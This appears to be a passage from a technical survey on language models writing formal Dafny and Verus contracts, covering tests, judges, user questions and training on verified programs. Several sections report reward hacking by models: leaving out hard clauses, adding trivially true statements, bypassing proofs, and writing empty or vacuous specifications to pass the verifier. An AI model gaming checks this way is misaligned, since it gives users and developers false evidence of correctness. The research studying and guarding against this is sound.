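Faria and colleagues took 110 Dafny programs, removed everything except the code, comments and tests, and had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write the contracts and other annotations. Within eight rounds, 108 of the programs verified along with their tests, at an average cost of about 8 cents per call. The contracts for 106 of the 110 programs were equivalent to the experts' versions.

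The other four were too strong. Three required the program to handle inputs that the description excluded, such as an empty array. The fourth required a search to return the first match, although the description allowed any match.

Ordinary assertions cannot catch a contract that is too strong, because it still implies the right answers. Faria and colleagues therefore added tests that should fail. For example, a search for 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3] may return position 0 or position 3, so Dafny should be unable to prove that the result is 0. If Dafny can prove it, the contract is too strong. With these tests, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four contracts.

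The tests also caught weak contracts. In seven of the 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 that the researchers examined, the program met its contract but the contract was too weak to prove the tests. A pipeline without tests would have accepted all seven programs.

Equivalence in 106 of 110 cases is much better than the rates in Xie and colleagues' table, but the task was easier because the programs were mostly short exercises and the models could read finished code. A model that reads a faulty program may accurately describe the faulty behaviour, and then only the tests would reveal the fault.

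### Where the right answers come from

In *Verus-SpecGym*, the examples come from people who had no part in writing the contracts. The tasks are from Codeforces, a contest site whose competitors try to break each other's programs with difficult inputs, known as hacks. The evaluation uses these along with the site's official tests, and divides them into four groups:

- valid inputs, which the precondition must accept;
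- invalid inputs, which the precondition must reject;
- right outputs, which the postcondition must accept;
- wrong outputs, which the postcondition must reject.

The first group would catch the maximum contract that covers only lists without negative numbers, because its precondition rejects [−3, −1]. Tests of the postcondition alone would miss that fault. The hacks exposed faulty contracts that had passed all the official tests, and the models' success rates fell steadily as the number and variety of tests increased. A high score on a small suite may therefore be weak evidence that the contracts are correct.

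Wang and colleagues used such tests to reject 23.6% of the contracts in accepted files. Of the contracts that passed, Verus proved 63.2% equivalent to the reference. The other 36.8% include both good contracts for which the proof failed and faulty ones that the tests missed. The labels for these tests also came from the reference program and contract, so an error in the reference could affect both checks.

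A user with a new request has no contest site to supply correct outputs. The request may contain an example or two, and the user may be willing to write a few more. A model can also generate useful inputs, but the outputs it gives for them depend on its own reading of the request. If that reading is wrong and the contract contains the same mistake, the examples will not reveal it.

### Comparing a contract with a description

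Users always supply a description, so a pipeline could compare it with the formal specification. Clover, a system that Sun, Sheng and colleagues published in 2024, checks whether a Dafny program, its plain-language description and its formal annotations are consistent with one another. The verifier can compare the program with the annotations, but a person or a language model has to compare either of them with the description.

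Comparing a contract with the user's request can catch an obvious contradiction, such as a contract for the smallest number when the user asked for the largest. It is much less useful when the request is ambiguous. For example, a request to remove duplicates is consistent both with a contract that keeps one copy of each duplicated item and with one that keeps none.

A model that judges contracts also misses faults that tests find. In *Verus-SpecGym*, a judge accepted 26% of the contracts that the tests had rejected. Wang and colleagues use two such judges but do not let either one flag a contract as faulty. One compares the contract with a reference. The other sees only the generated file and infers the intended behaviour from the program, so it would have no basis for detecting a misreading shared by the program and the contract. A judge needs only a model call, so it is a reasonable way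 to decide what to inspect first.

#### Translating a contract back into plain language

A pipeline can also translate the contract into plain language and show the translation to the user. Someone who cannot read quantifiers would still notice that "returns the smallest number in the list" is not what they asked for. A missing clause is harder to convey. Without `m in s`, an accurate translation would be "returns a number that no element of the list exceeds". Because the contract still resembles the usual one for a maximum, a model may instead write "returns the maximum", and the user would not see that a clause is missing.

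One way to test a translation is to have someone rebuild the program from it. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, do this for ordinary code rather than formal contracts. Their system takes a program that a developer wrote with an AI assistant, along with their conversation, and produces a plain-language specification. A second agent, which sees neither the program nor the conversation, writes the program again from the specification. The system then scores the result from 0 to 6:

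score = 3 × (share of tests passed) + 2 × (share of behavioural conditions met) + (1 if a model judges the whole to match the original)

In one example, where the task was to delete leftover records, the developer's own summary scored 0.5 and the generated specification scored 6. The summary had not mentioned that failed reads must be counted separately from failed deletions, and the second agent counted them together. Across 72 projects at the company where the researchers tested the system, the specifications averaged 5.06, and 5.74 after the system revised the weaker ones.

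This test finds omissions that matter to someone rebuilding the program. But it uses the original program as the standard, which assumes that the developer wanted whatever they accepted. If the developer overlooked a bug, a perfect specification would reproduce it.

The second agent can also fill a gap by guessing, and Paltenghi and Chandra rely on it to infer many details from the surrounding code. With a formal contract, such guessing would hide the gap. If a procedure is called `Max` and its contract requires only that the result is at least zero, most models would still write a program that finds the maximum. The rebuilt program would be correct, even though a program that always returns 0 would also satisfy the contract. Giving the procedure a meaningless name would make the test harder to pass by guessing.

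### Why agreement between authors is weak evidence

Asking several models for a contract should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each write a wrong contract for 20 of 100 requests. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right on about 64 requests and both wrong on about 4. Even if their wrong contracts always match, only about 6% of the contracts they agree on will be wrong.

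Now suppose that 16 of the requests have misleading wording that leads both models to the same wrong contract, and that each model also makes 4 mistakes of its own on different requests. Each is still wrong on 20. They agree on 92 requests and are wrong on 16 of those, so requiring agreement reduces the error rate only from 20% to 17%. As He and colleagues found with model-written tests, a single misleading sentence can lead to the same error in programs and in the tests used to check them.

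Liu, Xue and colleagues, in *Dynamic-Static Synergistic Selection Method for Candidate Code Solutions with Generated Test Cases*, describe how some methods for choosing programs reward agreement between programs and model-written tests. CodeT, for example, groups programs that pass the same tests, multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and picks a program from the group with the highest product. Suppose a user asks for code that removes duplicates from a list. If 7 of 10 programs keep one copy of each duplicated item and 8 of 10 tests expect that, while the other 3 programs and 2 tests remove every copy, the groups score 56 and 6. CodeT then picks a program that keeps one copy, even if the user wanted every copy removed.

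Liu and colleagues' own method keeps the inputs from the model's tests but discards the expected outputs. This removes one source of shared error, because wrong expected outputs can no longer eliminate a correct program. The method runs all the programs on those inputs and favours programs that agree with many others, giving more weight to agreement with cleanly written code. But the 7 programs in the example still agree with each other, so the method chooses one of them.

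Having different models write the contract and the program helps more with misread requests than with missing clauses. If only one model misreads the request, the program will usually fail the contract, which exposes the problem. A clause missing from the contract causes no such failure, whichever model writes the program.

If the pipeline requires a program to meet two contracts, each can supply conditions the other lacks. For example, if one contains only `m in s` and the other only the condition that no element exceeds `m`, together they fully specify the maximum. But requiring both also makes it more likely that a correct program is rejected, because it fails if either contract is too strong. If the contracts describe different tasks, such as finding the maximum and finding the minimum, no program can meet both for a list like `[3, 7, 5]`. The pipeline then returns nothing, which at least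 alerts the user that the contracts disagree.

Contracts written by several authors can also expose a fault in a trusted contract. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the 11 contracts for finding the smallest number in an array exposed such a fault. Their agreement did not prove the reference contract wrong, but it gave the reviewers a reason to check it.

### Asking the user which output is right

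If two programs meet the same contract but give different outputs for the same input, the contract is too weak to decide between them. The user may be able to tell quickly which output is right. TiCoder, which Lahiri and colleagues began developing in 2022, applies this idea to ordinary code. It samples several programs, looks for inputs on which they differ, and turns these into tests for the user to approve or reject. The user can also leave a case undefined.

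In Lahiri's example, a user requests the elements that two lists share. TiCoder prompts the user to confirm whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user rejects this, TiCoder removes the programs that keep repeated elements. The user can clarify their intent this way without reading a program or a formula.

In a study of 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-generated code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. They also reported a lower mental load with TiCoder. The study was small, used benchmark problems and was run by the people who built TiCoder. It did not test formal contracts, but a user shown an input and two possible outputs would see the same thing whether or not a verifier had checked the programs.

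#### Choosing the question

Each question takes the user's time, so it should eliminate as many programs as possible. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rates a question by the share of programs that its least helpful answer would eliminate. The programs in that paper process images, but the rule also works for ordinary code.

Suppose ten programs for removing duplicates from a list of numbers all meet a weak contract, which requires only that the result contains no repeats and that every element comes from the input. Six keep one copy of each number, three drop every number that appears more than once, and one always returns an empty list.

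| Input | Output of the six | Output of the three | Output of the one | Programs eliminated, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [] | 1 |
| [2, 2] | [2] | [] | [] | 4 |
| [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 3, 4] | [] | 4 |

The last two inputs have the same rating, but the last one is better because it separates all three groups. A user who finds none of the outputs right would eliminate all ten programs, and the pipeline would start again.

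Barnaby and colleagues keep asking the user questions until all the remaining programs behave alike. Their system found the intended program for 98% of 112 tasks after an average of 4.9 questions, while earlier methods found it for at most 65%. The earlier methods failed because an image recogniser sometimes made mistakes, such as missing a baseball bat in a photograph. The right program then gave an output that contradicted the user's answer, and the method discarded it. In a code pipeline, a hasty answer from the user could also eliminate the right program, so it would be unwise to delete programs permanently because of one reply.

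#### What the answer does not fix

The user's answer establishes the correct output for only one input. If the user chooses [1, 3, 4], the pipeline can eliminate seven programs, but the contract stays as weak as before and will accept the same mistakes in the next batch. Someone has to turn the answer into a general condition. Lahiri suggests two conditions for this case: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result.

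These conditions distinguish the two readings of the request, but they would still accept [4, 3, 1], which changes the order, and [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a repeat. A pipeline that used them to select programs would need at least one more clause, and rerunning the uniqueness test could reveal this.

The pipeline also needs the sampled programs to disagree before it can identify a question for the user. If the model follows the user's reading of the request only 3% of the time, ten samples have a 26% chance of including a program that follows that reading, and fifty have a 78% chance. The contract can also hide the disagreement. If it requires one copy of each number, programs that drop every copy of a repeated number fail verification, and those that pass all agree. To find the question, the pipeline would have to compare passing programs with rejected ones. Some of the questions this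 produces would waste the user's time, because many rejected programs are just wrong.

Lahiri lists the compute needed to generate many versions of a large program as an open problem. He also points out that most software development changes existing code. In that case, the old program and its tests are further evidence of intent. A user who asks for a bug fix probably wants most other behaviour to stay the same, so a pipeline could run the old and new programs on the same inputs and ask the user about the outputs that changed. The old program would be a poor guide to the correct behaviour where the bug occurs, but the comparison could reveal side effects of the fix that the user had not thought to rule out.

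## Training a model on the programs that pass

A pipeline that keeps the programs that pass accumulates verified code, and developers can train the model on it. This is useful because there is little verified code to learn from. For *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) searched public sources for Dafny programs and had only about 1,200 left after cleaning.

The simplest method is called rejection fine-tuning:

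```
1. Sample several candidates for each task.
2. Run the verifier and discard the candidates that fail.
3. Train the model to predict the remaining programs,
   token by token.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new model.
```

Reinforcement learning also uses the candidates that fail. It gives every candidate a score, called a reward, which might be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of candidates for the same task, and candidate i has the advantage

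A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where r_i is its reward. Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight candidates pass, each of the two has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. These numbers are the same whether a passing program is right or wrong. A correct program that fails for lack of a proof gets −0.6, so training pushes the model away from it. Rejection fine-tuning merely leaves that program out.

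### Why a false pass costs more in training

A false pass during selection gives one user a wrong program, and if the pipeline also trains on that program, it affects the model that writes all the later ones.

Suppose training works perfectly, so that for a given task the new model writes only programs like those that passed, in the same proportions. The precision ceiling then becomes the new model's success rate on a single sample. The first three rows of the table use the earlier example, in which the model writes a correct program 20% of the time and proves 60% of its correct programs. In the last row, it writes a correct program half the time, and incorrect programs are easier to prove than correct ones.

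| Wrong programs that pass (f) | Right before training | Passing before | Right after training | Passing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 20% | 16% | 75% | 100% |
| 50% | 20% | 52% | 23% | 100% |
| 90% | 50% | 75% | 40% | 100% |

The pass rate reaches 100% in every row, so a developer who watched only that number could not tell that training had made the last model worse than the first. Real training changes a model less completely than in this example, but its effects also spread to other tasks, including those with sound specifications, because the same model writes all the programs.

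Training can also reinforce a preference for programs that are easy to prove. In the earlier example with a fast algorithm and a slow one, a model trained on the passing programs would use the slow algorithm three times as often as before.

### Rewards for meeting a supplied specification

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Dafny tasks from Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark. The model received each contract and wrote only the program. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled without verifying, and 0 otherwise. Changing the contract or bypassing the proof also earned 0. On 265 tasks kept out of training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. At least 53% of the programs must have verified to reach that average, because a program that didn't verify earned at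 most 0.1.

Tan then read the outputs logged throughout training for five of those tasks. The programs had become short and repetitive. Some contracts constrained the result so little that a trivial program met them. Others contained a helper function that already computed the answer. A program that just calls the helper is correct, but writing it teaches the model little about solving the task. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain came from either fault, but they do show that protecting a contract from changes is not enough when the contract is weak.

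As a remedy, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution the specification gave away. The model earned less reward on the 1,149 tasks that remained. Its average on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The filter removed easy tasks as well as badly specified ones, so the drop from 0.581 to 0.247 does not measure how many of the earlier passes were false. Allowing the model up to four attempts per task, with the verifier's error messages in between, raised the share of verified tasks from 9.7% to 31.1%.

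*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a more detailed reward, based on the weighted share of proof obligations that a candidate discharges. An audit overrides the verifier and rejects any candidate that alters the specification or assumes what it should prove. Training raised the share of tasks that verified from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out DafnyBench tasks that required writing code, and from 56.3% to 100% on similar SWE-Proof tasks. The detailed reward also outperformed a pass-or-fail one. These are large gains in meeting specifications, but the audit cannot make up for a clause that was missing from the start, and DafnyBench's contracts were never meant to be complete.

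### When the model also writes the specification

If the model also writes the contract, it can raise its pass rate by writing contracts that are easier to meet. Suppose it writes a full contract for 80% of tasks and an empty one for the rest, and that 30% of candidates with full contracts pass, compared with 95% of those with empty ones. Empty contracts then make up 44% of the passing files. If the model learns after each batch to write empty contracts as often as they appear in the passing files, and the two pass rates stay the same, that share rises to 71% in the second batch and 89% in the third. In practice, the model would probably also get better at proving full contracts, which would slow the rise.

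Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) observed a similar escalation in *AlphaVerus*. Their system translates Dafny programs into Verus, writing the specification, code and proof for each. It puts translations that pass into the prompt as examples for the next round rather than retraining the model, so a bad translation that passes can still influence later ones.

In each round, the system first samples up to 256 translations of a program. If none verifies, it repairs the most promising ones in a tree search that favours candidates with more verified functions and fewer errors. Translations that verify then go through three filters:

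- A set of rules rejects known ways of bypassing a proof, along with trivial preconditions.
- A language model compares the translation with the Dafny original and rejects it if the specification or algorithm doesn't match.
- Another prompt has the model look for a simple program, such as one that returns an empty array, that meets the new specification. If one verifies, the system discards the translation.

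The third filter resembles DafnyCert's test with default results, except that a model chooses the trivial program. It can miss a weak contract that rejects the trivial program but accepts a more complicated wrong one. The comparison with the original can pass a contract that was already weak in Dafny, because a faithful translation is just as weak.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the filters by removing them in a run on 100 programs. The number of apparent successes rose, mainly because the model was bypassing the proof. The bypass first appeared in a single translation, but once that translation became an example, all the translations used it. After the researchers blocked the bypass, other faults appeared, including trivial specifications and specifications with small gaps.

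With the filters in place, the system collected 247 translations, about 44% of the programs it attempted. Aggarwal and colleagues then used these translations as examples for new tasks with human-written specifications. With 256 samples per task, Llama 3.1 70B solved 32.9% of the HumanEval tasks, up from 11.8%, and 65.7% of the MBPP tasks, up from 26.9%. Part of the gain came from also using the tree search on the new tasks. The model is old, but the comparison is useful because the researchers tested it on specifications it could not weaken.

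### Re:Form's comparison with a reference

Yan and colleagues trained models only to write specifications. Each model received a finished Dafny program and added a contract, loop invariants and other annotations. Most of the 20,000 programs in the data were translations from Python, with reference specifications written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen models of several sizes on 3,000 examples, then trained them with GRPO on another 4,500.

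Their first reward had one part for correct syntax and another for passing the verifier. The models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to add statements that were always true. The researchers therefore added a third part, the subset reward, for specifications at least as strong as the reference. If P and Q are the generated precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ those of the reference, Dafny has to prove

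- P₀ ⇒ P, so the generated contract covers every input that the reference covers;
- P₀ ⇒ (Q ⇒ Q₀), so on those inputs it allows no output that the reference forbids.

*VerusEval* uses almost the same two implications to check for contracts that are too weak, but in Re:Form the second implication assumes the reference precondition, so contracts that differ only on the empty list do not cause a false alarm. An impossible postcondition would pass both tests, since a falsehood implies anything, but the verifier would reject it because no program can meet it.

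The table compares the rewards on 512 held-out programs, with one attempt each.

| Model | Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Fine-tuning only | 48.0% | 26.6% |
| 3B | Syntax and verification rewards | 85.2% | 30.7% |
| 3B | Subset reward added | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| 14B | Fine-tuning only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14B | Syntax and verification rewards | 92.6% | 37.3% |
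| 14B | Subset reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Training the 14B model with the verification reward raised its pass rate by 30 percentage points, but raised the share of specifications that were strong enough by only 3. Training with both the verification and subset rewards raised them by 23 and 21 points. On harder programs that combined several functions, a 14B model trained with the subset reward reached the strength of the reference specification in 7.7% of cases, compared with 4.7% after fine-tuning alone.

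#### The 115 failures

Yan and colleagues also examined 115 failures of a 3B model trained with the subset reward. They classified 60 (52.2%) as weak specifications, 51 (44.3%) as unverifiable and 4 (3.5%) as trivial. Three of the trivial ones had the postcondition `true`, and the fourth stated that something equals itself.

Under this reward, weak but nontrivial specifications were 15 times as common as trivial ones. A vacuity test would have caught only the four trivial cases, and catching the other 60 required a comparison with something stronger. The true number of weak specifications may be lower than 60, because the category includes cases in which the comparison failed to parse. The percentages are shares of the failures only. If these failures are typical of the 3B model's held-out results, where about 58% of its specifications fell short, around 2% of all its specifications were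 trivial and around 30% were weak.

The analysis cannot show how common trivial specifications would be without the comparison to a reference. They were rare, but training had already discouraged them, because a trivial specification earns no subset reward unless the reference is trivial too. Yan and colleagues show examples from models trained without the subset reward but do not count them. The table does not provide a count either, because a specification that falls short of the reference could be trivial or could lack a single clause.

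The result is also limited because Claude wrote the references by reading the programs, so a specification as strong as its reference describes what the code does, including any bugs.

#### Wrong outputs instead of a reference

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the comparison with a test that gives partial credit. They run each program on several inputs, have a model alter the outputs to make them wrong, and reward a verified specification according to the share of wrong outputs it rejects.

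One of their examples is a program that finds the maximum of an array and returns −1 if the array is empty. Its tests include the wrong outputs 14, 100 and 3 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty array. A contract that requires a non-empty array and a result at least as large as every element rejects only the 3, so it scores 0.25. Adding the condition that the result is in the array, and dropping the restriction on empty arrays, raises the score to 0.75. The model can therefore get some reward for each clause it adds, whereas the subset reward gives nothing until the specification matches the reference.

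On a set of harder programs, a 7B model trained this way passed verification about 50% more often than one with fine-tuning alone, and its score for rejecting wrong outputs was 26% higher, both in relative terms. The reward depends on which wrong outputs are tested, as Post2Exe's results do, so it does not penalize a specification for allowing a wrong output that is not in the tests.

### Models that invent their own tasks

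Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, have one model write new specifications for another to solve. They start with 274 Verus specifications adapted from AlphaVerus's pipeline. The solver, a 3B Qwen model, makes ten attempts at each specification, and the system keeps at most one verified program per specification for rejection fine-tuning. They chose rejection fine-tuning over GRPO because Verus can reject correct programs, and GRPO could penalise the model for writing them.

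The solver's pass rate on a specification determines its difficulty label, which is easy at 80% or above, medium from 20% up to 80%, hard below 20% but above zero, and impossible at zero. The proposer sees 12 labelled examples and writes new specifications at a requested difficulty, which join the pool for the next round. The labels gave only loose control over difficulty, since the solver passed 55% of the time on specifications meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard.

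After this training, the solver passed 25.3% of the MBPP tasks and 16.2% of the HumanEval tasks on its first attempt. The same fine-tuning without invented tasks gave 11.0% on both. When the researchers trained on every program the solver wrote, including those that failed, the results were 11.3% on MBPP and 7.8% on HumanEval. The gain therefore depended on the verifier, even though it could check the programs only against specifications that a model had invented.

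The system screened those specifications only lightly. It removed duplicates and used Verus to check that each contract was well formed, which eliminated about half of them. Wilf and colleagues do not describe a test for weak or vacuous contracts. They call the verifier's signal non-exploitable, which is true only in the sense that a program must meet its specification to pass, and the trivial programs that Tan's model wrote also met theirs.

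A weak specification does a different kind of harm here than in AlphaVerus. The proposer invented the task, so there is no user whose intent a program could meet the contract and still miss. The harm is that the model learns little from training on that program. A vacuous contract would probably be labeled easy, since almost any program that compiles would pass, and it could then be used as an example for generating more contracts like it. Keeping only one program per specification limits the harm from each weak specification.

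The benchmark results count verifier passes on supplied specifications, so they show that the solver got better at meeting contracts, but not how it would behave if a user's contract left something out. A solver trained on weak contracts might then write the simplest program that passes, a habit it would have had less chance to learn from strong ones. Developers could reduce this risk by running DafnyCert's test with default results on each invented contract before training on it.
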